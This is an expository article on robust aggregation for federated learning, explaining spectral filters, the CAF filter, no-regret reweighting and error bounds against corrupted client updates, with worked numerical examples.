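# Outlier filtering and robust mean estimation for aggregating model updates from untrusted clients

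## Training with untrusted clients and why the plain average fails

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays on many separate devices, known as clients. A central server coordinates the training, and the clients send it only changes to the model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the name and the standard procedure in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind. For example, a keyboard that predicts the next word can learn from what people type without anyone collecting the text. However, the server has to combine numbers it cannot check. Robust mean estimation, the part of statistics that addresses this problem, studies how to estimate an average when an unknown minority of the inputs could be anything.

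### One round of training

Here, a neural network is a list of d numbers, its parameters. In a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, d is about 200,000. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) reports that d is typically above a billion for modern networks.

A round starts when the server picks some clients at random and sends them the current parameters. Each client trains on its own data by stochastic gradient descent. It takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which the model's error on those examples rises fastest), moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction, and repeats. It then reports its update, which is its final parameters minus the ones it received. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more examples, adds the average to the model and starts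 the next round.

A client can also report after a single step, in which case its update is a gradient times a step size. Distributed training in data centres often works this way, with worker machines in place of phones. McMahan and colleagues let clients take many local steps because phones upload slowly, and this cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. They mentioned corrupted updates from clients as one of several practical problems they did not address.

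### One client, any average

Suppose five clients report on a model with a single parameter. Four honest ones send 0.7, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.0. The fifth wants the server to end up with −10, so it sends −54, which brings the sum to −50 and the average to −10.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved the general version. Let the server compute any weighted sum λ₁V₁ + … + λₙVₙ of the clients' vectors, with no weight equal to zero, and let U be the vector the attacker wants. The last client gets exactly U by sending

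Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ.

With equal weights of 1/n, this is the calculation from the example, repeated for each of the d coordinates. Reweighting the clients does not help unless the server gives the corrupted client zero weight, which requires knowing which client is corrupted. An attacker who cannot see the other updates has less precise control over the average but can still dominate it by sending a large enough vector.

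### What the attacker can do, and what for

Computer scientists call a client like the fifth one Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for a machine that may misbehave in any way. In the usual threat model, an attacker controls f of the n clients, a fraction ε = f/n below one half, and the server does not know which ones. These clients collude and may send any vectors. They know how the server combines updates, and they see the honest vectors before choosing their own. The server is honest. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) also assumes that the server does not secretly run or hire clients.

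The assumed attacker differs slightly between papers. Lee and colleagues assume an attacker who has limited computing time and cannot predict the server's random choices, which matters if the defence is randomised. All these attacker models are pessimistic for a phone keyboard, where someone who has hijacked a thousand phones normally cannot read what the other phones send. But a guarantee that holds against the strong attacker also holds against weaker ones and against clients that are merely broken. Blanchard and colleagues considered stalled processes and skewed data samples as well as malicious clients.

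Attackers also have different goals. An untargeted attack aims to lower the model's accuracy across the board. A targeted attack leaves the model working on most inputs but causes errors of the attacker's choosing on the others, such as misreading one class of image. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input carries a trigger, such as a particular phrase or patch of pixels, while accuracy on ordinary inputs stays normal. Measuring accuracy will therefore reveal an untargeted attack but can miss a backdoor completely. For backdoors and targeted attacks, researchers also report the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered or targeted inputs on which the model gives the answer the attacker wanted.

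A robust average limits how far corrupted clients can shift the combined update, whatever their goal. This covers many attacks, though perhaps not all. Lee and colleagues concede that an attacker might succeed through updates that barely shift the average in any one step, and they put such attacks outside the scope of their defence.

### Spread in two dimensions and in a million

Throwing away absurd values, such as the client's −54, works well enough with one parameter but not with many, because of how vectors spread out in high dimensions.

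An update with two coordinates can be drawn as a dot on a plane, and the mean of many updates is the point where the cloud of dots balances. The variance along a direction is the average squared distance from the mean after every dot is projected onto a line through the mean in that direction. If the cloud is shaped like a cigar tilted at 45 degrees, with variance 9 along its length and 1 across it, then its variance is 5 along both the horizontal and vertical axes. The two coordinates also tend to rise together, and their covariance, the average product of their deviations from the mean, is 4. The covariance matrix is the table of these values, with 5 and 5 on the diagonal and 4 in the other two places.

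The top eigenvalue of that table, or its spectral norm, is the variance along the direction in which the dots vary most, which is 9 here. The trace is the sum of the diagonal, 5 + 5 = 10, and it equals the average squared distance of a dot from the mean. The trace is always at least the top eigenvalue and at most d times it.

The top eigenvalue of the covariance can be far smaller than its trace when a network has many parameters. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a distribution with variance 1 in every direction, where the top eigenvalue is 1 in any dimension but the trace is d, the number of dimensions. With a million parameters, a typical honest update is about √1,000,000 = 1,000 from the mean, even though it deviates by only about 1 in any particular direction fixed beforehand.

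An attacker can exploit this. Suppose 10 percent of the clients place their vectors 1,000 away from the honest mean, in the same direction. A distance check won't flag them, because honest updates lie just as far out. Yet the average moves by 100 along a direction in which honest updates have a standard deviation of 1. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) describes the general case, in which the plain average can be off by an amount proportional to ε√d even after the server has removed the obvious outliers. The attack in the example also raises the variance along its direction from 1 to about 90,000, and a spectral filter uses this increase to detect it.

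A guarantee that depends on the trace can weaken as networks grow, even if no single direction becomes noisier. Zhu and colleagues criticize much of the earlier work on hostile clients for this, and bound only the top eigenvalue in their own work.

### Four simple rules

Before filters reached federated learning, researchers had several simpler replacements for the average.

The coordinate-wise median treats each of the d coordinates separately. For each coordinate, the server sorts the n reported values and takes the middle one.

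The trimmed mean also works one coordinate at a time. The server drops a fixed number of the largest and of the smallest values and averages the rest.

The geometric median is the point that minimises the sum of its distances to all n updates. Minimising the sum of squared distances gives the ordinary mean instead.

Blanchard and colleagues introduced Krum, which scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to the n − f − 2 updates nearest to it. The server uses only the update with the lowest score.

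On the five numbers above, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median both give 1.0. Trimming one value from each end and averaging the rest gives 0.93. Krum with f = 1, which uses two neighbours per client, picks 1.1. All of these answers are reasonable, and −54 hardly affects them.

Krum scores each update only by its distances to its near neighbours. Blanchard and colleagues justify this restriction by showing how two colluding clients can defeat a simpler rule, under which the server picks the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. One client sends a vector so remote that it drags the mean of the whole set away from the honest updates. The other sends that displaced mean, which has the smallest total, so the server adopts it. When only near neighbours count, the remote vector does not help the displaced mean get chosen. The proof for Krum requires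 n > 2f + 2, so tolerating one attacker takes at least five clients.

The simple rules work fine in one dimension, but in d dimensions a small error in every coordinate adds up to a large one, and both medians can have an error that grows with √d (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019, *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*).

### From contaminated samples to filters

Statisticians worried about bad data long before anyone trained a neural network. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, notes that Simon Newcomb modelled irregular measurement errors in 1886. He credits John Tukey with recognising, in a 1960 paper, that departures from assumptions too small to notice can severely affect some standard procedures. Huber's 1964 paper, *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (reprinted in a 1992 collection), developed this into a theory for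 normal distributions with some contamination. Its best estimators lie between the mean and the median. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, treats it as the founding paper of the field.

In Huber's contamination model, each data point comes from the distribution of interest with probability 1 − ε and from an arbitrary noise distribution with probability ε. The adversary cannot see the good data and can only add bad points. Diakonikolas and Kane work with a stronger adversary, who can inspect the whole sample and replace up to a fraction ε of it with arbitrary points. Corrupted clients can react to the honest updates, but if the attacker had to pick its clients before the round began, it cannot choose which honest updates go missing. Such clients therefore fall between the two models, and theorems about the stronger adversary cover them.

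Robust statistics also provides a measure of robustness, the breakdown point, which is the fraction of the data an attacker must control to make an estimate arbitrarily bad. It is zero for the mean and one half for the median. Huber thought people overemphasized this measure. He said that uncritically insisting on breakdown points near 50 percent was as foolish as uncritically using methods with breakdown points below 5 percent.

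For data with many coordinates, the classical answer also goes back to Tukey. *Mathematics and the Picturing of Data* (1975) ranked points on a line by their depth, counting in from the nearer end, and extended the idea to the plane by drawing lines with a given number of points to one side. A point's depth is the smallest number of data points on either side of any line through it (in higher dimensions, any hyperplane), and the Tukey median is the deepest point. For a spherical normal distribution, this estimator's error does not grow with the number of coordinates, d, given enough data.

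It is hard to compute, because finding a point's depth is essentially the densest hemisphere problem, as *Exact computation of the halfspace depth* (2014) notes. That problem is to find the half of a sphere that contains the most of a given set of points on it. Johnson and Preparata, in *The Densest Hemisphere Problem*, gave an algorithm that runs in polynomial time for any fixed number of dimensions. When the number of dimensions can grow, they proved a discretised version NP-complete, so nobody knows a fast general method for it. By 1997 Huber was complaining that the robust methods of the day could not handle even a regression table of 2,000 rows and 50 columns. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017) quote him at length in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* and set out to address his complaint.

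Two groups independently found a way around this problem in 2016. Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016), in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*, gave a polynomial-time estimator whose error grows only with √(log d), compared with √d for the geometric median. It took a couple of seconds on a laptop for 5,000 points in 500 dimensions. Diakonikolas and colleagues removed the dependence on dimension for normal distributions and a few other families. Both groups assumed that the honest points come from a reasonably well-behaved distribution, and both used the directions of largest variance to find where the corruption might be.

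The first filters were not ready for use. Diakonikolas and colleagues found that the most direct implementation of theirs removed no outliers in many realistic cases, so they had to tune its thresholds on data. They also proved that filtering works for any distribution whose covariance has a bounded top eigenvalue, and federated learning borrowed this version of the result. The theorem requires roughly (d/ε) log d points. A training round with a few hundred clients and a million parameters has far too few, since it has thousands of times more coordinates than vectors.

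### What each kind of evidence can settle

The theory therefore does not automatically apply to deep networks, and several kinds of evidence help show how far it does. Proofs, whether about a single round or a whole training run, cover every attack the threat model allows, including those nobody has thought of yet, but only while honest updates stay within the assumed spread. Whether they do has to be measured. Phones are a difficult case because Blanchard and colleagues assume that all honest vectors come from one distribution, while McMahan and colleagues stress that one user's data will not represent everyone's.

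Analysis of the computation required shows whether a server can feasibly filter vectors with millions of coordinates. Training runs under attack show the damage to an actual network. A successful attack refutes a claim of protection, but a failed one may only mean that the attack was too weak. Deployed systems can show which defences operators choose and what problems they have met, though a system with no reported problems may never have been attacked.

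## How a spectral filter finds and discounts corrupted updates

A spectral filter relies on the extra variance that a coordinated attack creates, which the server can measure without knowing who is honest. The filter finds the direction in which the updates vary most. If the variance there is higher than honest clients would produce, it reduces the weight of the clients that cause it and repeats the search.

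### Why a large shift needs a large variance

Pick any direction and project every update onto it, so that each client contributes a single number. Put the honest mean at 0 and let σ² be the variance of the honest numbers. A fraction ε of the clients is corrupted, and all of them send t. The average over everyone is then

δ = (1 − ε)·0 + εt = εt.

Honest clients now have an average squared distance of σ² + δ² from this shifted average, and each corrupted client is (1 − ε)t away from it. Adding the two groups in proportion to their sizes gives

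variance = (1 − ε)(σ² + ε²t²) + ε(1 − ε)²t² = (1 − ε)σ² + ε(1 − ε)t².

The attack contributes the last term, which equals δ²(1 − ε)/ε because t = δ/ε. If the corrupted clients send different values, t stands for their average, and the spread among those values adds to the total, which makes the attack easier to detect. Diakonikolas and Kane prove the same identity for full covariance matrices, where the extra term points along the line between the honest and corrupted means.

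The same formula implies that if the variance along a direction is V, the corrupted clients have shifted the average along it by at most √(εV/(1 − ε)). This bound is of order √ε when V is of the same order as the honest variance.

If the honest variance is 1 and ε = 0.1, corrupted clients at t = 10 shift the average by 1 and raise the variance to 9.9, which is easy to detect. At t = 3, they shift the average by 0.3 and raise the variance to only 1.71. A server that knows the honest variance only roughly would have to accept those updates. The added variance grows with the square of the shift, so a modest attack is much harder to detect than a large one.

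The server can check for a shift without knowing which direction the attacker chose. The variance along that direction is at least δ²(1 − ε)/ε, and so is the top eigenvalue of the covariance. A small top eigenvalue therefore limits the shift in every direction, and unlike the limit from a distance check, this limit does not depend on the number of coordinates d.

The server can also keep the updates from many corrupted clients. Diakonikolas and Kane point out that corrupted vectors at an ordinary distance but in random directions may be impossible to tell from honest ones. These vectors largely cancel out in the average. Corrupted vectors do much harm only when a group of them points in the same direction, and the server can detect such a group because it raises the variance in that direction.

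The same calculation applies when the filter discards honest clients by mistake. Removing a fraction ε of the honest updates moves their mean by at most σ√(ε/(1 − ε)), which is a third of a standard deviation for ε = 0.1. A filter can therefore discard some honest updates without moving the mean far, provided that their number is limited.

### One pass of the filter

The server gives client i a weight cᵢ between 0 and 1, starting at 1, and repeats the following steps on the updates xᵢ.

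1. Compute the weighted mean μ = Σcᵢxᵢ / Σcᵢ.
2. Compute the weighted covariance matrix, which is Σcᵢ(xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ / Σcᵢ.
3. Find its top eigenvalue λ and the matching eigenvector v, a vector of length 1 that points in the direction of largest variance.
4. If λ is below a threshold ξ, return μ and stop.
5. Otherwise, score each client by τᵢ = ⟨v, xᵢ − μ⟩², its squared distance from the mean as measured along v.
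6. Multiply each weight by 1 − τᵢ/τₘₐₓ, where τₘₐₓ is the largest score, and go back to step 1.

The weighted average of the scores equals λ, so a client's score measures how much that client contributes to the excess variance. An approximate eigenvector is sufficient and weakens the guarantees by only a constant factor.

The threshold has to be low enough that a mean which passes is accurate, and high enough that the filter stops before it starts to eat into the honest clients. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2020), in *Robust estimation via generalized quasi-gradients*, use

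ξ = 2(1 − ε)σ² / (1 − 2ε)²,

where σ² is now a limit on the top eigenvalue of the honest updates' covariance. With σ² = 1 this is about 2.8 for ε = 0.1, 4.4 for ε = 0.2 and 30 for ε = 0.4. In the example above, the filter acts on the variance of 9.9 and accepts the variance of 1.71.

### Why corrupted clients lose more weight than honest ones

Twenty clients are enough to reproduce the example. Nine honest clients send −1, another nine honest clients send +1, and two corrupted clients send 10. The mean is 1 and the variance is 9.9. Each corrupted client scores 81, each client at −1 scores 4, and each client at +1 scores 0. The two corrupted clients are a tenth of the group but account for 162 of the 198 points, or 82 percent of the total score.

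Each pass reduces a client's weight cᵢ by cᵢτᵢ/τₘₐₓ, so the weight a group loses is proportional to its total weighted score. Here the corrupted clients lose all of their combined weight of 2, while the honest clients lose a total of 9 × 4/81 = 0.44. The new mean is about 0.025, the variance is just under 1, and the filter stops.

Corrupted clients lose more than honest ones whenever they hold more than half of the score. In the first pass it takes only a few lines to show when this must happen. The honest clients' average score is their own variance along v, at most σ², plus the squared distance δ² between their mean and the current mean. Their share of λ is therefore at most (1 − ε)(σ² + δ²). By the shift formula, (1 − ε)δ² is at most ελ, which leaves the honest share at no more than (1 − ε)σ² + ελ. This is below λ/2 as soon as

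λ > 2(1 − ε)σ² / (1 − 2ε).

With ε = 0.1 and σ² = 1, the right-hand side is 2.25. Above that value, the corrupted clients account for more than half of the total score, whatever updates they send.

In later passes, the argument must account for the weight that honest clients have already lost. Suppose they have lost no more in total than the corrupted clients have. The corrupted clients started with a total weight of f, so neither group can have lost more than f. At least n − 2f of the original weight therefore remains, and the weights are still close to an even spread over the honest clients. The limit on the honest share of the score still holds with a slightly larger constant, so the corrupted clients again lose more weight than the honest ones in the next pass. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt divide the first-pass threshold by a further 1 − 2ε to account for the lost honest weight.

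When the variance is below the threshold, a pass can remove more weight from honest clients than from corrupted ones. Suppose the two corrupted clients move to 3, where the variance is 1.71, and the server makes a pass anyway. The corrupted pair's weight still drops to zero, a loss of 2, but the honest clients lose 2.7 in total because their scores are now a sizeable fraction of the largest one. The mean still improves in this case, from 0.3 to about 0.1. But improvement is not guaranteed once honest clients lose more weight than corrupted ones, and a server that kept making passes could remove honest clients without limit.

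Each pass above the threshold reduces at least one client's weight to zero, so the number of passes is at most proportional to f. The count can be quite different when there are more data points than the d coordinates. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2023) note in *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* that most filters may need on the order of d passes, while newer ones need only a power of log d. In a federated round with a few hundred clients and millions of parameters, the limit proportional to f is far smaller than the one proportional to d.

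### Hard, randomised and soft removal

The six steps above reweight clients, but a filter can also drop them outright. Diakonikolas and Kane compare several ways to do so.

Hard removal discards every update beyond some cut-off distance from the mean along v. It works well if the server knows the shape of the honest distribution. For example, a normal distribution has about 0.3 percent of its mass more than three standard deviations from the mean. If 5 percent of the updates are that far out, nearly all of them must be corrupted, and the server can safely discard them. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that for normal data with enough excess variance such a cut-off always exists, and that fewer than a third of the vectors beyond it are honest.

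This reasoning fails if the server knows only a limit on the variance. An honest distribution with variance 1 can place 1 percent of its mass 10 units from the mean, so there may be no distance beyond which most vectors are sure to be corrupted. For this case, Diakonikolas and Kane remove clients at random, dropping client i with probability τᵢ/τₘₐₓ. As long as corrupted clients account for at least half of the total score, the filter removes at least as many corrupted clients as honest ones on average. They show that, with probability at least two thirds, the number of honest clients removed never exceeds a fixed multiple of the number of corrupted clients.

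The server can draw a separate random number for each client or a single one for all of them. In the example with twenty clients and the corrupted pair at 10, both methods always remove the two corrupted clients, and they remove each client at −1 with probability 4/81, or about 5 percent. With separate draws, the server loses 0.44 honest clients on average and rarely more than one or two. With a single draw, it picks a random cut-off between 0 and 81 and removes every client whose score reaches it. The average loss is the same, but the server usually removes no honest clients, and about one time in twenty it removes all nine clients at −1 together.

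Diakonikolas and Kane report that the single cut-off does well in practice despite its extra risk, since it tends to remove several points at once and finishes within a few passes on real datasets. They also argue that because the filter cannot do worse on average than the theory allows, a chance of unusually bad results implies a chance of unusually good ones. A server running thousands of training rounds may be able to tolerate this variation. The argument requires that the attacker fix its vectors before the server draws its random numbers.

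Soft removal reduces each client's weight by a fraction instead of removing the client with some probability. A client at −1 keeps 95 percent of its weight, whereas the randomised filters keep the client with probability 95 percent. Because soft removal is deterministic, the accounting of lost weight holds on every run. The drawback is that it is slow. Diakonikolas and Kane find that its typical running time is close to the worst case, because a pass may reduce only one client's weight to zero.

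All of these filters lose some honest updates by design. Diakonikolas and Kane trace the idea of looking along the top eigenvector to earlier work on learning linear separators from maliciously corrupted examples. The hard filter in that work removed only outliers, so its error grew with the logarithm of the dimension.

### The no-regret version

The proof above tracks weight from pass to pass. *Robust and Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation Made Simple, via Regret Minimization* (Hopkins, Li and Zhang, 2020) replaces this tracking with a standard theorem about repeated betting.

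In each round of the betting problem, a player divides a stake among n options and then learns each option's loss. The multiplicative weights rule lowers the stake on each option in proportion to its loss. The player's regret is its average loss minus the average loss of a fixed division of the stake chosen in hindsight. By the theorem, this regret becomes small after enough rounds, whatever the losses are.

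For the filter, the options are clients and the losses are their scores. The player's loss in one pass is the weighted average score, which is the top eigenvalue λ, or at least 7/8 of it with the approximate eigenvector that Hopkins and colleagues allow. The fixed division used for comparison puts equal weight on the honest clients and none on the others. The theorem holds for this division even though nobody knows which clients are honest. Its loss is low because honest updates vary little. The player's average loss must therefore be low too, so the top eigenvalue must have been small in at least one pass. The server returns the weighted mean from the pass where it was smallest.

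The calculation is short once the theorem is in hand. Let A be the average top eigenvalue over T passes, and let ρ be a number that no score exceeds. For ε up to 0.1, Hopkins and colleagues arrive at

(7/8)A ≤ (81/4)σ² + (1/2)A + 10ερ/T.

The term A/2 appears because the server measures honest clients' scores from the current mean. Corrupted clients may have shifted that mean, but the variance limits how far. With T = 10ερ/σ² passes, the last term equals σ². Solving for A gives about 57σ², which is rounded up to 60σ².

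This limit is much looser than the filter's 2.8σ² at the same ε. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt analyse the no-regret version more tightly and get about 11σ² when the steps are small. The betting argument is appealing because it is simple and carries over to other algorithms. Hopkins and colleagues use it to analyse both plain gradient descent on the weights and a faster method based on matrices of weights.

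Unlike in the filter, the server in this algorithm moves the weights after each pass to the nearest set in which they add up to 1 and no client has more than 1/((1 − ε)n). This cap directly keeps the weights spread over most of the clients, whereas the filter relies on its bookkeeping for that.

The other difference is the step size. The no-regret version divides every score by the same ρ in every pass, so a single corrupted client could send a vector so distant that ρ becomes huge and the weights hardly change. The server therefore has to discard the most extreme updates first. Zhu and colleagues' federated version removes an update if more than 2εn others are further from it than roughly √(d log n) times the standard deviation of the honest updates. The filter doesn't need this step because it rescales by the largest score in each pass. Even after pruning, the bound on the number of passes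 grows in proportion to d, which makes the no-regret version less attractive in theory when there are few clients and many parameters.

Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt also explain why such simple procedures work. Both versions use a form of gradient descent on the weights to make the top eigenvalue small. The problem is not convex. In one dimension, for instance, the variance is a concave function of the weights, so descent can normally get stuck far from the best solution. They prove that for ε below one third, every point where descent can get stuck has a top eigenvalue at most (1 − ε)²/(1 − 3ε)² times the smallest possible, or about 1.65 times for ε = 0.1.

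When the corrupted fraction ε is one third or more, some sticking points give arbitrarily bad estimates of the mean. The filter still works for any ε below one half, but only because it starts with equal weights. Their proof for the no-regret version allows any starting weights but only covers ε below one third. They believe a better analysis would extend this to one half when the weights start equal.

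### CAF, a filter that needs no variance bound

To use the threshold ξ, a server must know σ², but in federated learning it usually doesn't, because honest updates change in size and spread as training proceeds. If the server guesses too low, the filter keeps running after it has removed the attack and starts discounting honest clients' updates. Guessing too high lets attacks through.

Knowing the variance of the underlying distribution would not be enough to set a useful threshold either, because a small number of vectors in many dimensions vary far more along their top direction than the distribution they came from. Zhu and colleagues allow for this by multiplying the threshold by 1 + d log(d/p)/(nε), where p is the probability of failure that the server accepts. For 100 clients, a million parameters and ε = 0.1, this factor is above a million. The earlier attack, with a tenth of the clients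 1,000 units out, raises the variance to about 90,000. That is far above the roughly 11,000 expected from the ninety honest updates alone, but the filter would still miss the attack because its threshold would be in the millions.

*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) presents a filter that doesn't use the threshold. The covariance bound-agnostic filter (CAF) needs only an upper limit f on the number of corrupted clients, with f below n/2. It is designed for training in which clients add noise to their updates to protect privacy. Information about the honest updates may then be unavailable, and revealing it could compromise privacy.

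CAF computes the weighted mean, the top eigenvalue and the scores, and reweights the clients as before. It repeats this while the total weight is at least n − 2f, even if the variance already looks acceptable, and stores the mean from the pass with the smallest top eigenvalue so far. When the total weight falls below n − 2f, it returns the stored mean. Hopkins and colleagues had already used the same rule to choose among passes, although their algorithm needs a variance limit to set the size and number of its steps.

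The proof that CAF finds a good pass works by contradiction. Let σ² be the top eigenvalue of the covariance of the honest updates actually sent. Suppose the top eigenvalue in every pass were above 2n(n − f)σ²/(n − 2f)², which is the threshold ξ written in terms of n and f. Then the honest clients would never lose more weight than the corrupted ones, so they would lose at most f. The total weight would never fall below n − 2f, and the loop would never end. But each pass reduces another client's weight to zero, and 2f + 1 zeros are enough to end the loop. So at least one pass had a top eigenvalue at or below the threshold, and the pass that CAF keeps has one at least as small. The server does not need the threshold to run CAF. The link between shift and variance then bounds the error in terms of this small top eigenvalue.

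In a one-dimensional example with ten clients and f = 2, four honest clients send −1, four honest clients send +1, and two corrupted clients send 6. The honest updates have mean 0 and variance 1. The loop runs while the total weight is at least 10 − 4 = 6.

| Clients | Score, pass 1 | Weight after pass 1 | Score, pass 2 | Weight after pass 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four at −1 | 4.84 | 0.790 | 1.247 | 0 |
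| Four at +1 | 0.04 | 0.998 | 0.781 | 0.373 |
| Two at 6 | 23.04 | 0 | (no weight left) | 0 |

In the first pass the mean is 1.2 and the variance is 6.56. The corrupted pair has the largest score, so its weight drops to zero. The total weight is now 7.15, so the loop continues. In the second pass the mean is about 0.117 and the variance about 0.986, and CAF records this as the better result. The clients at −1 now have the largest score, because the mean has moved slightly towards +1, so their weights drop to zero. The total weight falls to about 1.5 and the loop ends. CAF returns 0.117, compared with 1.2 for the plain average. The second reweighting removed half of the honest clients, but this did not affect the result because CAF had already recorded it.

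The figures in the table come from dividing by the largest score among clients that still have weight. In the pseudocode of Allouah and colleagues, the server instead divides by the largest score among all n clients, including those whose weight is already zero. The termination argument works only with the table's version, because a pass is certain to reduce another client's weight to zero only if the client with the largest score still has weight. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt make the same slip in their formula for the step size. The federated filter of Zhu and colleagues avoids the problem by deleting clients once their weight reaches zero.

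Under the rule as printed, the two corrupted clients still set the scale after they have lost all their weight. Their score in the second pass is about 34.6, so the honest weights shrink by only 2 to 4 percent. The loop takes eight passes, although the proof allows at most 2f + 1 = 5, and it returns about 0.164. The later passes lower the variance slightly, from 0.986 to 0.973, by taking more weight from the clients at −1 than from those at +1, which pulls the mean further from the truth. The added error is small here, but the delay can grow large. If the corrupted pair sent 1,000 instead of 6, the printed rule would need more than 200,000 passes, so an attacker could stall the server by sending a large number.

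With the corrected rule, extreme values are a poor choice for the attacker. The pair at 1,000 would shift CAF's answer by less than 0.001, while a pair at 2.8 is far more effective. With the pair at 2.8, the first pass has a mean of 0.56 and a variance of 2.05, and the clients at −1 have nearly half the score of a corrupted client. Reweighting removes about half of their weight, the total weight drops to 5.9, and the loop ends after one pass. By then CAF has recorded only the plain average, so it returns 0.56.

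## What is proved about a single round

A filter stops once the variance looks ordinary, so part of an attack can remain in the average it returns. Theorems about a single round bound the resulting error. If the honest updates come from a distribution whose covariance has a top eigenvalue of at most σ², the filter's error is at most a constant times σ√ε, plus a sampling term that would be present without any attack. The main attraction of filters is that the number of coordinates d does not appear in σ√ε. However, d does affect the sampling term, which can be far larger than σ√ε in a round with a hundred clients and a million parameters.

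### The error rate

Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia (2020), in *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability*, proved a sharp version of this guarantee. Their attacker sees all n vectors and replaces a fraction ε of them. Write Σ for the covariance of the honest distribution, ‖Σ‖ for its top eigenvalue, tr(Σ) for its trace and p for the probability of failure. With probability at least 1 − p, a filter's error is at most a constant times

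√(tr(Σ) log r / n) + √(‖Σ‖ε) + √(‖Σ‖ log(1/p) / n).

Here r is the stable rank, tr(Σ)/‖Σ‖, which roughly counts the directions in which the updates vary noticeably. It equals d if the updates vary equally in every direction and is close to 1 if nearly all the variation lies along one line.

Only the middle term comes from the attack. Apart from the logarithm, the first term is the usual distance between the average of n honest vectors and the true mean. The last term is small and grows as the allowed chance of failure shrinks. With 100 clients and ‖Σ‖ = 1, it is about 0.37 for a one-in-a-million chance of failure.

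No estimator can improve on the dependence on ε or p by more than a constant factor. The filter requires ε as an input, but not ‖Σ‖. The logarithm of r disappears if the server first averages the vectors within random groups (bucketing). But Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia leave the constants unspecified and cover only values of ε below some small fixed limit, so an operator can't use their formula to calculate the error in a particular round.

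### Stability

The proofs isolate the one property that honest vectors need to have, which is called stability. Scale the honest distribution so that σ = 1. A set of honest points is (ε, δ)-stable if, after anyone deletes up to a fraction ε of them, two things still hold:

- the mean of the remaining points is within δ of the true mean;
- their variance around the true mean, in every direction, is within δ²/ε of 1.

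According to Diakonikolas and Kane, every known algorithm for robust mean estimation relies on this condition or a variant of it.

The condition on the mean covers both an attacker who removes inconvenient honest points and a filter that discards honest clients by mistake. The condition on the variance sets an upper and a lower limit. Because of the upper limit, a large variance must come from corrupted points. The lower limit prevents the honest points from having unusually little variance in some direction, which would let corrupted points add variance there without pushing the total above normal.

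Together these conditions let the server check how accurate the average is. If the top eigenvalue of the covariance of all the points is at most 1 + λ, their average is within a constant times δ + √(ελ) of the true mean. This refines the earlier link between shift and variance, because only variance above 1 increases the error bound.

The smallest possible δ depends on the tails of the honest distribution. In a single direction, deleting the most extreme 1 percent of points on one side of a normal distribution moves the mean by about 0.027 standard deviations. If we know only that the variance is bounded, that 1 percent could lie ten standard deviations out, and deleting it would move the mean by about 0.1 standard deviations. Diakonikolas and Kane give δ of order √ε under bounded variance, and of order ε√log(1/ε) for distributions with variance 1 in every direction and tails no heavier than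 a normal distribution's.

Both results require far more clients than a federated round has. For a million parameters and ε = 0.1, they require at least ten million clients, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

### Why nobody can beat √ε

Suppose a server receives ninety zeros and ten threes as updates to a model with a single parameter. If the ninety clients that sent zeros are honest and the other ten are corrupted, the right answer is 0. If all hundred are honest and their updates equal 3 one time in ten, the right answer is 0.3. The honest variance is 0 in the first case and 0.81 in the second, so both satisfy a limit of σ² = 1. The server receives the same numbers in both cases and has to give the same answer, so its error is at least 0.15 in one of them.

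In general, the attacker places its fraction ε at a distance of σ/√ε. The two candidate means then differ by σ√ε, and more clients or a better algorithm won't help. The attack at a distance of 3 that the threshold filter let through in the previous section was close to this limit.

The argument depends on honest updates occasionally being far from the rest. Without such tails, the unavoidable error is smaller. Diakonikolas and Kane give an error of order ε for a normal distribution with variance 1 in every direction, and of order ε^(1−1/k) when the kth moments are bounded as well as the variance. If 1 percent of the clients are corrupted, the errors, ignoring constants, are 0.01 for the normal distribution and about 0.03 for k = 4, compared with 0.1 when only the variance is bounded.

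Efficient algorithms need to be given the shape of the honest covariance to reach these better rates, for instance that it is the same in every direction. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia cite hardness results suggesting that this requirement is unavoidable for fast algorithms. A federated server doesn't have this information about its clients' updates, so √ε is the realistic rate. At that rate, cutting the corrupted fraction from 10 percent to 1 percent reduces the error only about threefold.

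### A bound for the vectors actually sent

Researchers in distributed learning often use a different kind of guarantee, which has explicit constants and assumes nothing about where the updates came from. *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (2023) defines it as follows. An aggregation rule F has robustness coefficient κ if, for any vectors x₁, …, xₙ and any set S of n − f of them,

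‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · λ_max(S),

where x̄_S is the average of the vectors in S and λ_max(S) is the top eigenvalue of their covariance. The bound has to hold for every set S because the server doesn't know which n − f clients are honest. Its answer must be reasonably close to the average of any group that might be the honest one.

For CAF, the filter that needs no variance limit, Allouah and colleagues prove this with

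κ = (6f/(n − f)) · (1 + f/(n − 2f))².

This follows from the limit on the top eigenvalue of the pass that CAF keeps, combined with the link between shift and variance.

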